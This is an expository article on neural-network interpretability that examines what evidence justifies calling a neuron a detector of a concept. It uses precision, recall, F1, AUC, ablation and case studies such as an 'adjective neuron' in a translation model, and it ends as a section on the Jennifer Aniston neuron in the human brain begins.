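# When a neuron counts as a detector of a concept

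## What it means for a neuron to detect a class

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number for each input, called its activation. In trained networks, researchers sometimes find a neuron whose activation is high for inputs of one kind, such as adjectives or photographs of airplanes, and low for nearly everything else. They then say that the neuron detects adjectives, or call it an airplane detector.

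Such claims belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training a modern network adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody assigns roles to the neurons, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one contributes. Reliable labels would let them understand a network part by part, but they award the labels on very different evidence. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) gathered the methods of 19 earlier studies and added some standard statistics. They compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron and found that only five passed two elementary checks.

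### Neurons, tokens and classes

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. The neuron multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.666. The activation function then replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a total of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero. After training, the weights are fixed, so the activation depends only on the input. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

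The word "neuron" is used a little more loosely in image networks, where it usually means a filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. The filter's output is a map with one number for each position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a channel and keep "neuron" for a single position in it. To get one number per picture, researchers have to average the map or take its maximum.

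A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron outputs an activation for every token. If each word in "The old bridge crosses a narrow river" is one token, a hypothetical adjective neuron might output 0.1 for "The", 4.2 for "old", 0.3 for "bridge", 0.0 for "crosses", 0.1 for "a", 3.8 for "narrow" and 0.6 for "river". The two adjectives have the highest activations. In "The old stone bridge is open", the same neuron might output 4.1 for "old", 2.6 for "stone" and 0.7 for "open". A grammarian would label "stone" a noun and "open" an adjective, so here the neuron is more active on a noun than on one of the adjectives.

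The class is the set of inputs that the neuron supposedly detects. Before counting hits and misses, researchers have to fix its boundary, using a rule, the judgement of human raters, or labels from another model. Every word belongs to many classes. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) shows one short sentence with five sets of labels, in which the verb "receives" is a word that ends in "s", a present-tense verb and the start of a verb phrase. A strong activation on "receives" fits all of these classes equally well, so only the neuron's activations on other words can distinguish between them.

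### Where the threshold lies

The neuron fires strongly on adjectives if its activations on them exceed some threshold. Activations have no natural unit, so a value of 2.6 means little without other activations to compare it with. A researcher can set the threshold as an absolute number, a percentile of the neuron's own activations, or a level relative to its baseline or maximum. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) set thresholds relative to the maximum for neurons in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. To choose a label for a neuron, they contrasted images that reached at least 80% of its highest activation with images that reached at most 20%, and ignored those in between.

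A percentile threshold fixes how often a neuron fires strongly. If "strong" means the top 1% of a neuron's activations, the neuron fires strongly on 1% of inputs, whatever it responds to. If 7% of tokens are adjectives, even a perfect adjective neuron can fire strongly on at most one adjective in seven.

### The two halves of consistency

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched language models for neurons that "fire if (and ideally only if)" a given feature is present in the text. A neuron meets the "if" condition when most members of the class activate it strongly, and the share that do is its recall, or hit rate. It meets the "only if" condition when most of its strong activations fall on members of the class, and the share that do is its precision. A neuron can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse.

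Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 tokens of text through a language model, and 700 of them are adjectives. At a moderate threshold, the hypothetical neuron fires strongly on 600 tokens, 420 of them adjectives. Its precision is 420 out of 600, or 0.70, and its recall is 420 out of 700, or 0.60. The table shows the results at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Strong activations | Adjectives among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | False-positive rate |
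|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| Middle | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.9% |
| Low | 2,000 | 630 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 14.7% |
| None: every token counts | 10,000 | 700 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 100% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two. At the high threshold, the ordinary average of 0.98 and 0.14 is 0.56, while F1 is 0.25. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of tokens that are adjectives and cause strong activations by the number that meet at least one of those conditions: 420 ÷ (600 + 700 − 420) = 0.48. IoU equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two always rank neurons in the same order, but IoU is lower. Comparing an IoU from one paper with an F1 from another will therefore give a wrong impression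 of the neurons.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-members on which the neuron fires strongly, here 180 out of 9,300, or 1.9%. This differs from the share of strong activations that are wrong, which is 180 out of 600, or 30%. The gap between the two rates depends on how rare the class is. Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the neuron and the label agree, overstates the neuron's performance even more than the false-positive rate does. It is 95.4%, but a neuron that never fired would score 93%.

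The last row of the table is the baseline. Calling every token an adjective earns an F1 of 0.13, so an F1 of 0.25 is weaker than it may look. The top row shows why so many neurons look convincing at first. A researcher who reads a neuron's 100 strongest activations and finds 98 adjectives has measured precision at a high threshold, but has learnt nothing about the 602 adjectives the neuron missed. Lowering the threshold picks up most of those adjectives, but also 1,370 other tokens.

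Precision and recall can also suggest how a label is wrong. According to Gurnee and colleagues, low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron either responds to something broader than the class or is polysemantic, meaning it fires for several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the class, such as when a neuron labelled as a detector of French responds only to French nouns.

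High recall is no more reliable on its own than high precision. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, confirm a neuron's label if it fires on at least 80% of the pictures that Google Images returns for that label. Their crosswalk neuron fired on 88.7% of crosswalk pictures and 28.9% of pictures for other labels, a fair separation. When Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure on another collection of scenes, 32 of 64 neurons met the 80% threshold. One of them, a "fence" neuron, fired on 98.75% of fence pictures but also on 77.85% of the others. It would be a much worse detector than a crosswalk neuron in the same network that had lower recall, firing on 81.25% of crosswalk pictures, but fired on only 23.42% of the others.

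They also tested, on held-out pictures, whether each neuron's activations tended to be higher for its own label than for other labels. Three of the 32 neurons failed. The fence neuron passed easily, which shows how weak the test is, since a neuron can fire on nearly everything and still pass by firing somewhat harder on fences.

### Measures that need no threshold

Every figure in the table depends on the threshold, so some researchers prefer measures that cover all thresholds at once. The most common is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the top of the activation range to the bottom. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn member of the class has a higher activation than a randomly drawn non-member, which is how *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues,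 2023) defines AUC. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the points from the table's four rows gives the adjective neuron an AUC of about 0.91.

Average precision is a weighted mean of the precision at each threshold, where each weight is the recall gained by lowering the threshold to that level. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau and colleagues (2020) treated every unit of a language model as a classifier of sentences and ranked the units for each concept by average precision. The four rows give the adjective neuron an average precision of about 0.56, while a neuron that fired at random would score about 0.07, the base rate of adjectives. The adjective neuron's AUC is higher, at 0.91, because AUC divides the false alarms by the large number of non-members, while average precision compares them with the hits.

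A third option is Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the activation and the label (1 for a member, 0 for a non-member) rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1 and takes into account the size of each activation.

Which of these deserves trust? Oikarinen and colleagues begin with a neuron that fires only on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect precision, since everything that makes the neuron fire is an animal. The label "dog" gets perfect recall, since every dog makes it fire. IoU gives 0.5 to "animal", 0.67 to "dog" and 1 only to "pet". (Their paper uses the two names the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron. What it reports as "recall" is precision in the sense of the table above.)

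Their two checks generalise this example. They took neurons with a good label and damaged the class, either by deleting a random half of its members or by doubling it with random non-members. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons under each kind of damage, both with real neurons from vision and language models and with idealised ones. Precision never dropped when they added false members, and recall dropped for only 46% of real neurons when they deleted true ones. F1, IoU and correlation passed throughout. AUC in the form that Bykov and colleagues use dropped for only 53% of real neurons when half of the class was deleted, chiefly because most classes are rare, so the deleted members are a small share of the non-members they join. Average precision, with the neuron again as the classifier, dropped for 99% and 96% of real neurons in the two checks, and did poorly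 only on idealised neurons for classes that made up half of the data.

Bykov and colleagues had found that searching for the combination of classes with the highest AUC favours a narrow class that the neuron ranks almost perfectly, even if the neuron also fires on much else. For one neuron in an image network, the best combination was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the pictures and has an AUC of 0.96. When they required broader classes, the AUC fell to 0.92 for a description that covers 0.7% of the pictures and to 0.82 for one that covers 1.6%. They therefore set a minimum size for the class.

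AUC is still used, however. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models that read protein sequences, assigns each neuron to the concept with the highest AUC. It also counts neurons whose activations are reliably low on a concept, by inverting the score. Requiring a detector to fire strongly is a convention, since a neuron can carry just as much information through low activations.

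When we already know a neuron's function, as we do for the output neurons of a classifier, we can test which measure picks the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation did best, ahead of average precision, F1 and IoU. They say this is because a threshold throws away information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

### What the neuron is up against

Precision, AUC and the false-positive rate all depend on the non-members in the test, which the experimenter is fairly free to choose. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the danger with politicians. Suppose the test compares politicians' names with random tokens. Very few random tokens name a person who is not a politician, so a neuron that fires on every person's name will pass as a politician neuron.

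Suppose a made-up dataset contains 500 names of politicians and 9,500 random tokens, 40 of which happen to name other people. A neuron that fires on any person's name fires on 540 items, 500 of them politicians, so as a politician detector it has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 1. If the names of 500 actors and athletes replace the random tokens, its precision falls to 0.50, no better than firing on everything.

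Using only people's names has the opposite defect. It can reveal that a neuron fires on people in general, but it cannot distinguish a politician neuron from one that fires on all political content, such as the words "The Democratic Party", because the test contains no political text apart from names. Gurnee and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing non-members, and it is hard to see how there could be one. The non-members have to include text that tests each rival explanation the researcher wants to rule out, so the researcher has to think of those explanations first.

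*Induction Meets Biology* treats every remaining token in a large body of data as a non-member. This avoids hand-picking and keeps the class as rare as it really is, but near misses may then be so few that they hardly affect the score. For some concepts, the paper also leaves out ambiguous tokens. This avoids disputes about labels, but it removes cases close to the border of the class, where a good detector and a mediocre one differ most. Oikarinen and colleagues also stress the need to test a description on different data from the data that suggested it.

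### Correlating, being used and being mistaken

Everything so far concerns a statistical match between activations and labels. The word "detect" often also suggests that something depends on the signal and that the signal can be wrong. A smoke detector's signal sets off an alarm, for example, and burnt toast can cause a false alarm.

Philosophers who study representation in neural networks have separated these commitments. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition,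 and applies them to whole patterns of activations, of which a single neuron's activation is the simplest case.

The information criterion is the easiest to meet. It is usually measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. At the middle threshold in the table, the uncertainty about whether a random token is an adjective is 0.37 bits, and learning whether the neuron fires removes 0.13 of them. The fence neuron would pass the criterion in Yetman (2025), *Representation in large language models*, which requires only that mutual information be above zero. Yetman does not treat this as enough for representation, because almost everything correlates with almost everything else to some degree. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It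 represents the streets and not the ink, because a traveller's route depends on what the map shows of the streets.

Activations recorded on labelled text can't show whether a network uses a neuron's signal, because that is a causal question. The standard test is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or another fixed value and seeing how the output changes. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it activates together with the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben finds only weak evidence that single neurons meet this standard. Many supposed concept neurons match their concept only loosely, and removing them often makes little difference.

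A drop in performance after ablation is not enough evidence by itself, because the neuron may carry several kinds of information and ablation removes all of them. Harding therefore asks that an intervention leave other information intact as far as possible, and that the output get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the experiment has disturbed something else, presumably tense. A lack of any change is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same signal. Sajjad and colleagues point out that searching for such groups means ablating every possible combination of neurons, which is not feasible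 in a large network.

In the sentence about the old stone bridge, the invented neuron fired on the noun "stone". This shows only that the neuron's response disagrees with the grammarian's label, not that the response was an error. The neuron may respond to any word that describes a following noun. In that case it was correct both to fire at "stone" and not to fire at "open", and the researcher chose the wrong class. In the terminology of *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information is always true and only a representation can be false. Smoke indicates fire, but if there is smoke without fire, the smoke indicated something else. We therefore have to say what a signal is for before we can call it false.

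Harding answers this by looking at the task. In a thought experiment, a language model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could test this by changing the activations to indicate a noun, leaving everything else alone as far as possible, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. If it does, the original activations misrepresented the word. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate how the rest of the network uses the activations, usually by training small classifiers on them.

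Yetman rejects this third criterion because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is correct. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. This is a good objection to making error part of the definition of representation in general. It seems weaker against the word "detector", which people ordinarily apply to things that can give false alarms, and it doesn't affect the requirement of a causal role. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, when a representation ought to help explain behaviour across many. This matters in practice for neurons, because an ablation that matters for one kind of text may not matter for another.

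The case of "stone" at least has a definite test, which is to lower the neuron's activation on that word to its level on other nouns and see how the network's output changes. If the output improves, that would be evidence that the activation was an error. If it gets worse in a way that fits losing a description of the bridge, the better conclusion is that "adjectives" was never quite the right name for the class.

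## An adjective neuron in a translation model

The adjective neuron that fired on "stone" was a made-up example, but researchers have reported a real one. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied a kind of translation model that newer designs have largely replaced. In a catalogue of neurons from one English-Spanish model, they call neuron 133 an "adjective detector" and report an F1 score of 0.56 for it.

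### How the neuron came to light

The models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. One LSTM, the encoder, reads the English sentence, and another, the decoder, writes the translation from the encoder's states. Bau and colleagues examined the 500 neurons in the upper layer of the two-layer encoder. Activations there lie between −1 and 1, so a neuron can respond to a word with a strongly positive or strongly negative value. The text came from United Nations documents. For each of five target languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish), they trained three models, each on a different set of 500,000 sentences. They trained three more models only to reproduce the English sentence, for a total of 18.

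The researchers assumed that separately trained networks learn similar things, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another network probably does something important. They recorded each neuron's activation on every word, correlated it with the activations of every neuron in the other models, and ranked neurons by their strongest correlation, positive or negative. They were not looking for adjectives, and they examined what the top neurons responded to only after ranking them. Where they could, they checked their impressions against part-of-speech labels from the program spaCy.

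Neuron 133 ranked eighth out of 500 by its single best match in any other model. A stricter ranking takes a neuron's best match in each of the other models and scores the neuron by the weakest of them. Neuron 133 is not in the top 20 of that ranking, where 13 of the neurons track a word's position in the sentence. Something like neuron 133 therefore exists in at least one other model, but perhaps not in all of them.

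The high-ranking neurons matter as a group. Setting the top 50 to zero in an English-Spanish model lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. But the top of the ranking also contains neurons for position, conjunctions and punctuation, and losing those would damage any translation. Bau and colleagues report no ablation of neuron 133 alone, so its contribution is unknown.

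### What an F1 of 0.56 supports

An F1 score requires a rule for which activations count as "adjective". Bau and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model. This method usually fits one bell curve to the neuron's activations on adjectives and another to its activations on all other words, and scales each curve by how common its class is. A word is then labeled an adjective if the adjective curve is higher at its activation.

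Suppose a neuron's activations average 0.43 on adjectives and 0 on other words, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases, and 7% of words are adjectives. An activation of 0.3 is nearer to the average for adjectives, but other words are 13 times as common, so the method classifies the word as a non-adjective. The boundary is at about 0.46, above the average for adjectives, so the neuron misses more than half of them. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.45 and its F1 0.56, but its AUC is 0.94. As this invented example shows, a neuron can separate the classes fairly well and still have an F1 of 0.56.

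Quite different neurons can also get the same score. Precision and recall could both be 0.56, or one could be 1 and the other 0.39. Bau and colleagues do not report the two separately, so neuron 133 may miss most adjectives or fire on many other words. The score also does not depend on the sign of the activations, so a neuron with strongly negative activations on adjectives would get the same score.

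The score is well above that of calling every word an adjective, which would be 0.13 if 7% of words were adjectives. A harder baseline to beat is a dictionary that gives each English word its most frequent part of speech, whatever the sentence. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), this dictionary got 91.6% of the tags right. A classifier with access to all the neurons studied in a translation model's encoder got 93.5%, so using all those neurons cut the dictionary's errors by less than a quarter. These accuracies cover all parts of speech and can't be compared directly with an F1 score for adjectives, but the dictionary would very probably still find adjectives better than neuron 133 does.

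Bau and colleagues also note that 0.56 is the best F1 for adjectives in this model, so no other neuron detects them better by this measure. For plural nouns, the best neuron in the same model reaches 0.87, so a single neuron can track a grammatical class much more closely than neuron 133 tracks adjectives. A finding by Dalvi and colleagues may help explain this. They found that networks spread open classes such as verbs, which have many members and keep gaining new ones, over far more neurons than closed classes such as conjunctions. Adjectives are also an open class, so neuron 133 may be one of many neurons that help represent them.

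### A list of words or a part of speech

The catalogue also gives the share of each neuron's variance that word identity explains. The calculation compares the variance among occurrences of the same word, averaged over the text, with the neuron's total variance. For neuron 133, the variance within words is 13% of the total, so word identity explains 87%. The word's position in the sentence explains only 0.14%. Words that occur only once inflate the 87% figure because their activation cannot vary, but probably only slightly, since the same calculation gives about 6% for some of the position neurons.

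Word identity explains 87% of the variance in neuron 133's activation. This is compatible with the neuron responding to a list of words that happen to be adjectives, regardless of grammar, but doesn't establish it. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so even a perfect adjective detector would depend heavily on word identity. Suppose that 7% of a text is adjectives and that 3% of it consists of words such as "public", which are adjectives half the time. Word identity would explain 88% of the variance in a neuron that output 1 on every adjective and 0 on everything else, compared with 100% in a neuron that gave each word a fixed activation. Neuron 133 is therefore not a pure word list, because context accounts for some of its activation, but that context may have nothing to do with adjectives.

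Words like "public" can show whether the neuron detects adjectives, because they are adjectives in some sentences and nouns in others. The table shows how three simple kinds of neuron would respond to them. The third column covers "proposal", a noun that ends like the adjectives "global" and "national". The ending matters because these models build their representation of each word from its characters.

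| What the neuron responds to | "public" in "a large public debt" | "public" in "members of the public" | "proposal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of words that includes "public" | High | High | Low |
| The ending "-al" | Low | Low | High |
| Adjectives | High | Low | Low |

Testing one word would not be enough, because a neuron might respond to something else in those two sentences. A proper test would collect many occurrences of words such as "public", "official", "individual" and "objective". For each word, it would compute an AUC, which measures how often an adjective use gets a higher activation than a noun use. A word list would score 0.5, whatever its F1 on ordinary text, and a true adjective detector would score close to 1.

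For the result to be reliable, people would have to check the labels, since an automatic tagger is most likely to mislabel these words. If the encoder reads only from left to right, the test would also need sentences that differ before "public". The encoder's activation at "public" would be the same in "the public debt" and "the public demanded", because it would not yet have reached the word that shows whether "public" is an adjective or a noun.

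Bau and colleagues report no such test for neuron 133. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports a weaker description. Of the neurons in its layer, neuron 133 has the activations that best separate words tagged as adjectives from other words, and it responds mostly to the word itself.

### Tense and parentheses

A tense neuron in one of the English-Arabic models has the same F1 of 0.56. Its activations tend to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". The endings "-s" and "-ed" alone could produce this pattern. The neuron's weakly positive activations on the plural nouns "videos" and "punishments" suggest that spelling does play a part.

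However, its activation is negative on "held", which has no "-ed". Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron captures context as well as spelling. That seems too generous, because "held" is common in United Nations documents, where it often describes meetings, and the model could simply have learnt it as one more past-tense word. Verbs such as "put" and "set", whose past tense looks like their present, would be a better test, similar to "public" for neuron 133.

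The tense neuron also has better counterparts. Bau and colleagues found the 15 neurons that correlate with it most strongly in the other translation models. All 15 were among the five best predictors of tense in their own model, and nine were the best. In the three models that only copied English, the correlations were at most 0.33, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 in the other two English-Arabic models. Translating a verb into Arabic requires knowing its tense, but copying it does not, so the difference suggests that the neurons exist because translation needs them.

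The best evidence for tense comes from intervention. In an English-Spanish model, Bau and colleagues took the single neuron that best predicted the tense of the translated verb and replaced its activation with a fixed value calculated from its averages for past and present. When they pushed past-tense verbs towards the present, the Spanish verb came out in the present tense 67% of the time. Pushing present-tense verbs towards the past succeeded 49% of the time, and in another 42% of cases the translated word had neither tense. Overall, the translations lost about two BLEU points. Using the five best neurons for each property, they could change a noun's number 37% of the time and its gender 21% of the time.

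They report no intervention of this kind for adjectives, and it is less obvious what effect to look for. Word order is one possibility, because Spanish usually puts the adjective after the noun, as in "deuda pública" for "public debt". If the decoder uses neuron 133 as a signal for adjectives, lowering its activation on "public" should sometimes disturb the order of the two words or their gender agreement, but should mostly not affect the choice of words.

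Parentheses are another useful comparison, because a word like "conference" can appear inside or outside them, so the word itself is little help in predicting which. Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron in each of the 15 translation models that best predicts whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. The F1 scores range from 0.37 to 0.76, and 13 of the 15 are at least 0.54. In those 13 models the second-best neuron never exceeds 0.44, so detection seems to depend largely on one neuron. In the other two, the best neuron scores 0.37 or 0.38 and the second-best is almost level with it, so neither model appears to have a dedicated parenthesis neuron.

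The model with neuron 133 also has a parenthesis neuron, with an F1 of about 0.6. Word identity explains only 31% of its variance. Its F1 is close to the adjective neuron's, but the case for calling it a detector is much stronger, because a dictionary could match or beat the adjective neuron and would do badly on parentheses. The same argument applies to a neuron in this model that marks the beginnings and interiors of noun phrases, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.72. Word identity explains 30% of that neuron's variance.

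### Single-word and syntax neurons in GPT-2

Later language models contained both kinds of neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Like Bau and colleagues, they correlated every neuron with every neuron in the other models, but over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their cut-off of 0.5.

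To sort these neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label on every token, which comes either from the token's spelling or from spaCy. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label removes:

1 − [(1 − β) × variance when the label is "no" + β × variance when it is "yes"] ÷ total variance

where β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". For a yes-or-no label, this equals the square of the Pearson correlation between label and activation.

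Each neuron in the most common family fires approximately if and only if the current token is one particular word or piece of a word. These single-word neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Some of them respond differently to "on" as a separate word and "on" as part of a longer one. Other neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and these syntax neurons appear at every depth.

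A neuron could score high for "plural" by firing on a few hundred common plural nouns, so a high score doesn't show whether it responds to the grammatical category or only to particular words, the same question that arose with neuron 133. To find out, one can remove the variance that word identity explains, then measure how much of the remainder the grammatical label explains. For neuron 133, the label "adjective" could add at most 13 percentage points. If the label added nothing, the neuron would be responding only to a list of words, even if its F1 was high.

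A syntax neuron in the first layer is more likely to depend on the token itself, because it receives little information about the surrounding words. GPT-2 has neurons that respond to context in a simple way, such as one that fires when the previous token contains a comma, but most of these neurons are in layers 4 to 6.

### Ranking every neuron for a concept

Bau and colleagues started from important neurons and looked for labels, whereas Suau and colleagues started from the label and ranked all the neurons in a model. For each concept, they sorted the sentences by each neuron's activation and scored the resulting order by average precision. The highest-scoring neurons are the concept's "experts".

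In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) applied the method to Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The concepts were the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, and the sentences were the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait. A neuron scores 1 for extraversion only if its value is higher on all 12 extraversion statements than on any of the other 48.

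Sixty statements are very few for a search over the model's roughly 459,000 neurons of this type. If every neuron ordered the statements at random, about 66 would still have extraversion statements in all of the first five places. Harada and Hamada also select neurons by rank. They map the top 1,000 for each trait, and when they intervene, they change the top 30% of a layer or of the whole model. A cut-off by rank always returns the same number of neurons, however poorly they separate the concept, so being in the top 30% is no reason to call a neuron a detector.

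Their interventions show that a good ranking of neurons does not guarantee control over the output. They raised the activations of neurons selected for one trait and lowered those of neurons selected for another. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the trait from the model's activations, then switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers were harder to change. The best shifts reached about 50%, the effect varied by trait, and the answer often changed to a trait other than the target.

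Antverg and Belinkov (2021), whom Gurnee and colleagues cite on the difficulty of drawing causal conclusions about neurons, had warned of this kind of confusion. A probe can find information in a model's activations whether or not the model uses it, so a ranking of neurons based on a probe can confuse what a neuron encodes with what the model uses.

Dalvi and colleagues produce such a ranking by training a classifier to predict parts of speech from all the neurons at once, then ranking the neurons for each tag by the size of their weights. If two neurons carry the same signal, the classifier may share the weight between them or give nearly all of it to one, depending on its settings, which Dalvi and colleagues chose to balance these outcomes. They check the ranking by removing neurons from the classifier's input, which shows which neurons the classifier depends on. Only ablation in the translation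 model can show whether the translation depends on the same neurons.

Average precision avoids the problem of shared weight because it scores each neuron separately. But it is no better at showing whether the model uses a neuron. An adjective neuron could rank first by average precision without affecting any translation.

### Adjective labels in recent models

Researchers now attach labels such as "adjectives" to neurons in much larger models, often using another language model to write the descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which looks for small sets of neurons that control a behaviour. One task is subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron at each word, they estimate how much the change in its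 activation between the singular and plural versions of the sentence contributes to that preference.

The description of neuron 14016 in layer 15 begins "activation occurs on adjectives". In this task, the neuron contributes at the subject noun ("secretaries") and the preposition after it ("near"), neither of which is an adjective here. Its score at the preposition, 0.056, is the highest of all the neurons listed. Arora and colleagues observe that middle-layer neurons at these two words generally encode whether the noun is singular or plural, which a reader would not expect from the description.

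The description could still be right. Each neuron has two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, and a single score covers both. The negative description of neuron 14016 concerns words that introduce a topic, and the negative activations may be the ones that matter in these sentences. Alternatively, the neuron could fire on adjectives in most text but have another function here.

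A second neuron, in layer 24, is labeled "comparative adjectives". Arora and colleagues found it when they asked the model, in nine languages, for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold". It contributes mainly to the answers for "slow", where it averages 2.55% of the total, compared with 0.17% for the other words. Its contribution separates the "slow" prompts from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. This AUC measures the neuron's contribution to the output, whereas a detector's AUC measures its activation on members of the class. The label also doesn't explain why "slow" stands out, since all six words are adjectives and no prompt asks for a comparative.

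Arora and colleagues give no precision or recall for either description. There is an estimate of the Llama neurons' effect on particular answers, but no count of how many adjectives or other words they fire on. Neuron 133, by contrast, has an F1 score but no measurement of its own effect.

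## The Jennifer Aniston neuron in the human brain

Neuroscientists called cells detectors long before anyone labelled neurons in language models. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from a frog's optic nerve. Some fibres responded best to a small dark object moving through their part of the visual field, and kept responding when the lighting changed. For a frog, such an object is usually an insect, so "bug detector" became a popular name for these fibres, one that combines a description of their response with a guess about its purpose.

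In 1967, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one familiar object or face. About two years later, Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a fictional neurosurgeon who removes several thousand "mother cells" from a man obsessed with his mother, then turns to grandmother cells. "Grandmother cell" became the usual name for a neuron that responds only to one person, and most researchers who used the term did so to reject the idea. Horace Barlow's more moderate single-neuron doctrine of 1972 held that few neurons are active at the higher levels of the brain at any time, and that each carries a lot of information.

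### What counted as a response

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began. Fine wires at the ends of the electrodes picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories.

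The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects on a laptop. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face. A first session with about 94 pictures identified those that produced a neural response. A later session showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, with an average of 89 pictures in total.

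In 21 of these later sessions, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", in which they could not separate the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. A multi-unit that responds to two people may therefore contain two neurons that each respond to one of them.

The researchers counted each unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median of the picture's six showings. A unit counted as responding to the picture if this median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures appeared. By this rule, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures shown, on average.

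The rule measures a response against the unit's own baseline, so the same number of spikes can be strong for one unit and ordinary for another. The unit later known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron averaged 0.02 spikes at baseline. Five standard deviations above that is only 0.82 spikes, so the threshold for this unit was the rule's minimum of two spikes. A multi-unit with a baseline of 2.64 spikes would need about eleven, if its baseline spikes came at random. Using the median also requires some consistency, because a unit can pass only if it fires at least twice on three or more of the six showings.

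### One person against everyone else

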